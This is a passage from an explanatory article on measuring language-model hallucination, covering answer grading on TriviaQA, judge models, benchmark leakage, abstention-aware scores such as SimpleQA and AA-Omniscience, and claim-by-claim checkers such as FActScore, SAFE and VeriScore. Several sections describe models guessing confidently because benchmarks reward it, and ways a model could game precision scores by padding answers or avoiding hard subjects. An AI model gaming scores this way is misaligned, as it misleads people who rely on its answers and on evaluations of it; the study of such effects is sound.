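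A fixed answer format can reduce the errors further. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee et al., 2025) compares two ways to extract the final answer from a reasoning model's output, which is long and hard for a program to search. The first looks for phrases such as "the answer is". The second gives the model its output again, followed by the word "Answer:", and has it write a short final answer. The second method raised TriviaQA scores for all five models tested, by 3 to 20 points. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 42.7% to 55.3%. Part of the increase may come from giving the model a second chance to answer, since the new answer sometimes differs from the one in the original output.

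Jo and colleagues then checked 100 of the short answers by hand. String matching had wrongly rejected 10 and wrongly accepted none. Some small open judge models did much worse on other samples of 100 answers. With one grading prompt, Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 correct answers, while a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 accepted 64 of the 70 incorrect ones. A judge model can in principle recognise correct answers that are worded differently, but a poor one can introduce more errors than it removes.

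### High scores and leaked questions

Even with a perfect grader, TriviaQA could show only small differences between the strongest models. ChatGPT-4 answered 90.2% of the EVOUNA questions correctly in 2023, and some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time and those with badly malformed gold answers, but they kept questions whose gold answers were merely false, which a model would get right only by giving the same false answer.

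String matching makes this problem worse. Containment match rejected 9.4% of ChatGPT-4's correct answers. At that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 91%. Small differences between high scores can therefore reflect phrasing. Suppose two models each answer 97% of the questions correctly, but because of how they phrase their answers, the matcher accepts 91% of one model's correct answers and 94% of the other's. Their scores would be about 88% and 91%.

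A high score could also mean that a model saw the test questions during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check for this on four open base models, which have been through only the main stage of training. Each model gets some solved examples and a test question, then keeps writing after it has answered. If it writes out another test question in full, with the correct answer, that question counts as leaked.

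The share of leaked TriviaQA questions was 0.3% or less in all four models, while the share for HumanEval, a programming test, reached 96% in Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. So the check found no sign that these models memorised TriviaQA in the same way. But it detects only text that a model reproduces almost word for word, so it can miss questions that a model learned from but can't recite.

According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), paraphrases, discussions and synthetic text based on test questions can remain in the training data after developers remove exact copies. This seems especially likely for TriviaQA, because its questions were on public quiz websites before the benchmark existed. A correct answer that a model remembers from such a website is not a hallucination, but if many of its answers come from there, the model's score will overstate how reliably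 it answers questions that have never been in a quiz.

### The claims that a short-answer score leaves out

Better aliases, a fixed format or a more capable judge model would make it easier to tell whether "Sinclair Lewis" is the right answer. But if the grader checks only the name, none of them would catch the false birthplace in "Sinclair Lewis, who was born in Chicago".

The human judgements in EVOUNA have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues told the annotators to judge only the direct answer and ignore any explanation after it. This is one reason containment match appeared to accept so few bad answers, because the annotators would have accepted the reply with the false birthplace too. Kamalloo and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT's answers tended to include extra information, which made hallucination more likely. But when they classified the correct answers that exact match had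 rejected, they considered only the part of a long reply that contained the answer.

The quiz rules that Li and colleagues adapted are stricter. They allow extra details that do not contradict the answer, but an inaccurate description makes the answer wrong, so the reply about Chicago would fail. But applying these rules requires checking the extra details, and the gold answer "Sinclair Lewis" does not include his birthplace.

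Suppose a model always names the right person but adds three other claims that TriviaQA doesn't check, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. It would score 100%, although about 27% of its replies would contain at least one false claim. In a biography with 50 claims, a question about the person's name would test only one of them.

The other claims in an answer may also be more or less accurate than the one the question asks for. A quiz question determines which fact the model must supply, but the model chooses many of the facts in a long answer itself, so it could avoid those it would get wrong or add obscure details that no quiz question would ask for. Most of the small models in the SLAQ experiment were also less accurate on the same facts in long answers than in short ones. Even with careful grading, TriviaQA can't measure how large that difference would be for another model.

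## Grading short answers by meaning and counting abstentions

String matching rejects many correct answers because of their wording, and it scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a false answer. Researchers address the first problem by comparing meanings instead of words, usually with a judge model, and the second by counting abstentions separately. With both changes, they can estimate how often a model answers falsely, although this hallucination rate depends heavily on which questions the denominator includes.

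### From trained classifiers to judge models

Before judge models became common, researchers trained smaller programs to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. One of these, BEM (2022), compares numerical representations of the answers' meanings. Li and colleagues found that BEM's reliability varied with the style of question, so they built PEDANTS, which needs less compute and makes decisions that are easier to inspect. It first estimates the question's type (who, when, where and so on) and which of seven rules for judging quiz answers applies. A simple statistical classifier then combines these estimates with the word overlap between the answers. PEDANTS can therefore require an exact date but accept another form of a person's name.

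PEDANTS learned partly from judgements by GPT-4, which was a strong judge but slower and more expensive than PEDANTS. Many recent benchmarks use a judge model directly. The judge takes the question, the gold answer and the response, and returns a grade. In principle, it doesn't need to be able to answer the question, because it only has to compare the response with the gold answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, published the full instructions for such a judge in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of specialist knowledge. The judge should accept "San Francisco" when the gold answer is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city. It should overlook a misspelled name, but reject "1.5" as the version number of a software library when the gold answer is "1.5.0".

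Even careful instructions can be inconsistent, so two competent judges could follow them and grade some numbers differently. These instructions require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer, yet they accept a height of "1.75" when the gold answer is "1.73 m". They also count "100.2 million" as correct when the gold answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the gold answer is 28.

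### How judge models go wrong

Weak judges often accept wrong answers. Jo and colleagues found this with the distilled R1 model, and Li and colleagues found it with the open models they tested. A fluent sentence with the wrong name can closely resemble one with the right name, so a judge has to detect that the different name makes the answer wrong.

A judge may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the gold answer. It could then reject a correct answer that conflicts with its training, or accept a false one because it would have given the same answer. The second error would be hard to spot if the judge and the tested model learned the same falsehood, and it would inflate the scores of models that resemble the judge.

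Researchers usually check a judge model by comparing its grades with people's on a sample of answers, as Zhao, Hooi and Ng did in their study of reasoning length. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges with manual grading and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with people more closely than GPT-5 did. This suggests that a model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it grades.

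Human judges don't always agree with each other either. In Li and colleagues' PEDANTS study, two annotators judged each of 6,626 answers, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also describes a *Jeopardy!* question whose expected answer was "laparoscope". A contestant said "endoscope", which the show's officials ruled wrong and later accepted. So when a judge model disagrees with one person, the person may be mistaken.

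### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Grading by meaning still leaves the question of what to do with "I don't know". OpenAI's SimpleQA has a judge sort every response into one of three groups: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its cleaned-up successor, SimpleQA Verified, keeps the same groups. If *c*, *i* and *a* are their shares of all questions, then

- accuracy = *c*
- error rate = *i*
- accuracy among attempted questions = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

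The last column of the table adds accuracy among attempted questions to OpenAI's results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Not attempted | Accuracy among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

Accuracy among attempted questions reflects how much more often o4-mini guessed wrong, but a model could get a perfect score by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

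SimpleQA's F-score is meant to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, which simplifies to 2*c* / (1 + *c* + *i*), where *c* and *i* are the fractions of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The score is about 24% for o4-mini and 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But it still rewards guesses that are unlikely to be right. One more guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would benefit from guessing even when it had only a 16% chance of being right.

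SimpleQA has also become too easy for models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, and an estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. More than half of the remaining errors could therefore come from faulty questions.

### What AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is harder. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues tested leading models on them to make sure the set was difficult. The tested models cannot search. They are told to give only the answer, and to say so if they don't know it, because that is better than a wrong answer.

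The judge can also grade an answer as partly correct, such as "25" when the gold answer is 24.8. If *p* is the share of partly correct answers,

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) = *i* / (1 − *c*)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, which is 23.6% of all questions. If it answered 80% correctly, the same hallucination rate would mean wrong answers to only 11.8% of all questions.

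The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (*c* − *i*). It subtracts a point for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, so a score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. The table shows four models from the November 2025 launch. Jackson and colleagues report the accuracy of all four, the hallucination rates of three and the index for Claude 4.1 Opus. The other figures follow from the formulas and are approximate.

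| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Correct, out of correct and wrong answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 54% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the four because it abstained so often. When it did answer, it was the least likely to be right. It might suit someone who wants a model that hands difficult questions to a search engine, but the fifth column is more useful to someone who will act on whatever answer appears.

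A model can also have a low hallucination rate and know very little. In an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but not consistently less likely to guess.

The index also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer.

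### The latest figures

The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, so scores are not comparable with those from the original version. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers.

Hallucination rates varied widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In November, the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

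The model with the best overall score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is close to the top of that range. At maximum effort, it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 12/21, or about 57%.

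The rate is sensitive to small changes because so few questions remain in the denominator. If the judge had wrongly failed 2 correct answers per 100 questions, the true rate would be 10 out of 19, or 53%. The rate can even rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 gave one more correct answer per 100 questions in place of an abstention, it would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12 out of 21 (57%) to 12 out of 20 (60%).

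This quirk can affect Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this benchmark and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. In the example, the extra correct answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract 0.14 points for the higher hallucination rate, slightly lowering the model's index score. The net score avoids this problem, since it would rise from 67 to 68.

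### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests don't reward abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess can only raise the score. A model with no information about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly. On 365 such questions, a model that always guesses would expect about one point and 364 false answers. A model that always abstains would score zero, so a ranking by accuracy would place it below the model that guesses.

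"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still place "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Several of the nine also use judge models, which can further reward guessing because they occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

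More knowledge would reduce a model's need to guess but not remove it. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions are unanswerable, so no model can reach 100% accuracy, regardless of its size or search ability. They also argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. If a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

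*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

This is above zero only if *q* > *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. To get a chosen threshold *t*, the test designer sets *k* = *t* / (1 − *t*). (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this formula gives 3.)

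Exams for people have long used such penalties. India's engineering and medical entrance exams are examples, as are earlier versions of the American SAT.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Researchers had penalized wrong answers in hallucination tests before. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to state the penalty in the prompt. For example, a question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. The second is to use these stated penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. They argue that a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence if every other test continued to reward guessing.

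A made-up example shows why the stated penalty matters. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and can estimate exactly how likely it is to answer each one correctly. The chance is 95% for 40 of them, 60% for another 30 and 20% for the last 30. The table compares three policies, using AA-Omniscience's definition of the hallucination rate.

| When the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
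|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 62 | 38 | 100% | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| If more than 50% sure | 56 | 14 | 32% | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| If more than 75% sure | 38 | 2 | 3% | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, but its hallucination rate ranges from 3% to 100%. Each policy also gets the best score under one of the three penalties. If the test instructions don't include the penalty, the ranking partly depends on whether the developer happened to choose the same threshold as the test designer. If the instructions do include it, one model can do best at every threshold by changing when it answers.

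Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by setting several thresholds and comparing how many correct and wrong answers the model gives at each. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which would often sound unnatural in conversation.

### Would it work?

A model can follow the policy that earns the most points only if it can tell fairly well when it is likely to be wrong. There is some evidence that models can. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers after the main stage of training closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred responses. This fits the claim that later training encourages overconfidence, but it doesn't show that benchmark scoring was the cause, because the later training changed many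 other things.

AA-Omniscience tells models in its prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but only 3 of the 36 models tested at launch gave more correct answers than wrong ones. This did not test the proposal, because the prompt does not state the penalty for a mistake. Still, models that guess despite being asked not to may need training with penalties as well as a stated penalty in the prompt.

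Choosing the penalty is also difficult, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong release date for a film. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the use and the user, so a general benchmark can't practically use it. They argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if everyone can see it. That seems right for comparing models, but a hospital would still need to set a penalty that reflects its own risks before relying on the ranking.

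Three grades also leave little room for a useful but uncertain answer. One question in AA-Omniscience's grading instructions asks who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The sample response says the model doesn't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the gold answer, yet the judge must mark the response as not attempted. Someone who can look up both names would find that response much more helpful than a bare "I don't know", but both get the same grade.

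Long answers fit the three grades even less well. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date gets the same grade as one with twenty invented awards. They note that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination in such cases, which requires grading each claim separately.

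## Checking long answers claim by claim

Most tools for grading long answers split each answer into claims, look for evidence about each claim, check whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts into a score. The choices made at each step can change the score a lot.

Take this two-sentence biography of Sinclair Lewis, which gets his birthplace wrong:

> Sinclair Lewis was an American novelist who was born in Chicago and won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1930. His novel *Babbitt* came out in 1922 and is still a delight to read.

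A program could check it in six steps:

1. It splits the text into five claims: Lewis was an American novelist, he was born in Chicago, he won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1930, his novel *Babbitt* came out in 1922, and the novel is still a delight to read.
2. It makes each claim understandable on its own, for example by changing "he was born in Chicago" to "Sinclair Lewis was born in Chicago".
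3. It drops the last claim, because nobody can check an opinion against evidence.
4. It retrieves evidence about the other four, such as the Wikipedia article on Lewis.
5. It compares each claim with the evidence and finds support for all of them except the one about Chicago.
6. It calculates the score. Three of the four claims have support, so factual precision is 75%.

A program that kept the opinion and found no support for it would report 60%. Another program might drop the opinion and split the rest into seven claims (Lewis was American, he was a novelist, he was born in Chicago, he won the Nobel Prize in Literature, he won it in 1930, he wrote *Babbitt*, and *Babbitt* came out in 1922). Six of those are true, so that program would report 86%.

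### Four tools

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored claims instead of sentences because one sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information, as did 40% of the sentences in the biographies ChatGPT wrote. They first paid annotators about $4 per biography to check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Factual precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which searches the web. They then automated the process.

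SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and checks claims with Google instead of Wikipedia. It came with LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4 that ask for detailed answers about concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the approach to answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) for their experiments on the length of GPT-4o's answers.

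| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore | BAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Everything in the answer | Everything in the answer | Only checkable claims | Everything in the answer |
| Make claims understandable alone | No | In a separate step | While splitting | Only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim |
| Drop claims | No | Those it considers irrelevant | Opinions, advice and fiction, while splitting | No |
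| Retrieve evidence | Wikipedia page on the subject | Five Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim | Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed |
| Aggregate | Precision | Precision and coverage | Precision and coverage | Precision |

All four use a language model to split the answer and to judge most or all of the claims.

### How finely to split

There is no single correct way to split a text into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) found that the same small model produced an average of 22.9 claims per text with FActScore's splitting instructions and 8.3 with VeriScore's.

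Splitting an answer into very small claims can count the same information several times. In one example from Song and colleagues, SAFE split a description of Longwood House into four claims: it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence confirms only that it is a Napoleonic museum, the first two claims are supported and precision is 50%. Precision would be zero if the whole description counted as one claim.

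Short claims can also lose the context needed to check them. FActScore may extract "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without recording which film. SAFE fixes this by rewriting every claim, which is slow. VeriScore gives the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so the model can replace pronouns with names as it extracts the claims.

Three human raters compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, Song and colleagues had asked the raters to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, and they had designed VeriScore to produce such lists. The comparison shows that VeriScore does this well, but not that its final scores are more accurate than SAFE's.

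Leaving out uncheckable content matters most for answers that are not purely factual. VeriScore found 2.31 checkable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when it wrote stories. A tool that checked every sentence of a story would count invented events as errors.

Deciding what is irrelevant is harder. In the human version of FActScore, annotators marked a claim as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the request or depended on an earlier unsupported claim. These claims lower the score, and excluding them would raise Perplexity's precision from 71.5% to about 85%, because it often copied unrelated material from its search results. SAFE tries to remove irrelevant claims automatically, but Song and colleagues found that it also removes some that are worth checking. Zhao and colleagues left this step out of BAFE because they saw no completely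 irrelevant statements in the answers they studied.

### When the parts are true but the whole is not

Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove the part that is wrong. Song and colleagues examined an answer which said that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A program could confirm that he won and that he had this reputation without finding evidence that the victory solidified it.

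VeriScore tries to keep such connections by allowing longer claims. Its claims from answers to general questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. But longer claims are harder to check, because search results must support every part and the connection between them.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen, that her father's annulment of his marriage put her status in doubt, that she was excluded from the succession and that her half-brother became king. The biography has high factual precision, but it leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and came to the throne.

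Newer tools try to split sentences only where it helps. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts with whole sentences and draws a graph of each one, with points for the people, things and dates it mentions and lines for the factual connections between them. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three steps apart, *ElementCheck* checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks the connections one by one. If some remain uncertain, it rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again.

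Wang and colleagues report that ElementCheck had the best average score across five underlying models among the tools they tested. Magomere and colleagues instead trained a small model to split text in a way that suits the checking program. With this splitter, the checker's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 on supported and unsupported text) was 71.8%, compared with 69.8% when the same model followed VeriScore's instructions without the training and 65.5% when it followed FActScore's. Better splitting therefore helps, but many errors remained even with the trained splitter.

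### When the evidence is missing

FActScore measures whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia for biographies because it covers many people and rarely contradicts itself. But a true claim counts as unsupported if the program checks the wrong page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia confirms this in its article on the film but not in its article on Flaherty.

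Annotators sometimes count a page's failure to mention a claim as evidence against it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and classified seven as errors that are visible only after reading the whole page, often because the page omits something it should mention if it were true. One was that the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. The omission seems a weak reason to call this claim false, since a Wikipedia article could easily leave out someone's donations.

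Searching the web finds more evidence but still leaves many claims unresolved. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so only about 6% of the unsupported claims in this sample were contradicted. Some of the inconclusive claims were probably false too, but we can't treat the share of unsupported claims as the share of false ones.

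One reason is that VeriScore and SAFE read only the short snippets shown in search results. VeriScore found no support for a claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era. Snippets can also miss evidence in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long document. Fan and colleagues point out that an ambiguous phrase in a snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

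### How often the tools agree with people

Zhao and colleagues also ran FActScore and SAFE on the 786 biography claims they used to test BAFE. The table compares each tool's verdicts with the majority verdict of the three annotators.

| Tool | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
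| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

At these rates, checking one biography of each of the 183 people, one after another, would cost about $90 and take 88 hours with SAFE, or about $12 and 22 hours with BAFE. Having people check them, as Min and colleagues did, would cost about $730.

BAFE did better than SAFE with far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a Wikipedia article gives more context than a set of snippets, and because SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results or added distracting ones. BAFE's makers ran this comparison, and they tested on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, which suit a tool that searches Wikipedia first. BAFE's advantage could be smaller on other subjects.

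FActScore's low agreement with the annotators is partly due to the test. The annotators could find support anywhere on the internet, while FActScore looked at a single Wikipedia page. It may do better at judging whether that page supports a claim.

The 70% figure can still be consistent with the error rate below 2% that Min and colleagues' paper claims for automatic FActScore. That error rate is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Labelling claims at random would give a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score of 42.5%.

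No single version of automatic FActScore kept its error below 2% for all three systems. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for Perplexity. A tool can therefore estimate one model's average precision well while being unreliable about individual claims, and its estimate may be less accurate for another model.

Agreement also depends on how many of the claims are true, as it does with string matching on TriviaQA, so these figures are most useful for comparing tools on the same claims.

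### Why precision is not enough

Scoring by precision alone favours answers that are very short or padded with safe statements. If 88 of an answer's 100 claims are supported, adding 20 obvious truths raises its precision from 88% to 90% without correcting any errors.

FActScore also leaves out cases where the model declines to write a biography, so a model can improve its score by writing only about famous people. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a model abstains and how many claims it makes. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 answered slightly more often and made about 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37, so it gave readers many more true facts and also more false ones.

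SAFE and VeriScore combine precision and coverage in a single score called F1@K. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones,

- precision *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
- coverage *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*K* is the number of supported claims needed for full coverage. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The table compares a short answer, in which 19 of 20 claims are supported, with a long one, in which 88 of 100 are.

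| Answer | Precision | Coverage if *K* = 64 | F1@64 | Coverage if *K* = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Long | 0.88 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |

The long answer scores much higher than the short one when *K* is 64, but the short one scores slightly higher when *K* is 20. For an answer with fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*). At *K* = 21, the short answer scores 38/41, or 0.93, which is lower than the long answer's score, so raising *K* from 20 to 21 reverses the order.

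Like SimpleQA's F-score, F1@K can reward guesses that are unlikely to be right. With *K* = 64, the short answer scores 0.45, so adding a claim with only a 23% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, coverage can't rise, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim.

Song and colleagues set *K* for each kind of task to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracted from the tested models' answers. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. These values are more sensible than one number for every task, but they depend on which models are tested. Adding several wordy models would raise *K* and lower the scores of models whose answers had not changed.

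Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show how much answer length can affect VeriScore. The June 2023 version wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0. The November version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to its shorter answers. A reader who wanted brief answers might still have preferred the November version.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 checking the claims, but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims rather than all extracted claims. Since some extracted claims lack support, this usually gives a lower *K*, which penalizes short answers less. F1@K scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same task.

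F1@K also measures coverage only by counting supported claims, all with equal weight. The biography of Mary I would get full coverage without explaining how she became queen if it contained *K* other supported claims.

Medical benchmarks have a similar problem with length. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against a list of things a good answer should include, so long answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore lowers the scores of answers longer than 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones. Of the eight models compared, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9), because its answers averaged more than 4,200 characters. Which model looks best depends on the size of the adjustment, just as it depends on *K*.

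### When one bad claim fails the whole answer

Averages make little sense if a single error ruins an answer, as it might in a summary of a patient's records. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a tool built for such cases. It checks answers against a document the user supplies, so it measures faithfulness to that document, not factual accuracy.

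HallDetect divides the document into overlapping passages of different sizes. For each claim, a small model estimates how likely each passage is to support the claim and how likely it is to contradict it. The claim's score is

score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer. Otherwise it combines the scores using a geometric mean, which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average would.

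This rule catches isolated errors that an average would hide. But like any count of answers with at least one false claim, it penalizes long answers, and the checker's mistakes increase this penalty. A checker that wrongly rejected 2% of faithful claims, independently of one another, would flag about 64% of faithful answers with 50 claims.

### Error rates near 1% on LongFact

Recent models make few errors on the older tests of long answers. OpenAI tested its models on LongFact and FActScore's biography prompts for the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Its reasoning model o3 listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. It then checked the claims in batches of ten, searching the web and marking each one true, false or unsure. The table shows the error rates per claim for gpt-5-thinking and o3.

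| Model | Web browsing | LongFact: concepts | LongFact: objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

OpenAI found that, without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors per claim as o3 on all three sets of prompts. Browsing helped most with biographies, where it lowered o3's error rate per claim from 24.2% to 5.7%. This is probably because many of the biographies are of obscure people, whom a model can look up but may not remember well.

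The improvement over o3 is too large to dismiss easily. o3 was also the grader, so any bias towards its own answers should have made the gap look smaller. But these are precision figures, which don't show how much useful information the answers contained. Even at an error rate of 1.1% per claim, about 42% of answers with 50 claims would contain at least one error if the errors were independent.

The exact rates are less certain. OpenAI reports that people agreed 75% of the time with a similar grader's verdicts on claims from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The company inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader usually found more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but with a quarter of the verdicts in dispute, it is hard to know whether a model's true error rate is 1% or 3%.

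LongFact also seems to have been fairly easy from the start. In Song and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with only 1.8 billion parameters had a VeriScore of 70.3 on LongFact but 14.1 on biographies. LongFact asks about well-documented subjects, and the model can choose which facts to include.

### A harder test with citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to avoid these easy subjects. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Half of the questions about research come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. In each conversation, another language model reads the answers and asks two follow-up questions, so the model being tested gives three answers.

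Outside programming, models must cite a source for their factual claims. The judge takes up to five claims from each answer and checks whether the source exists and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. Unlike SAFE, the judge can open web pages and PDFs, and it can stop searching once it has enough evidence, up to a limit of five searches.

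Reading the full source seems to help. The judge agreed with people on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The gap between the first two is about four claims out of just over 120, so it could be due to chance.

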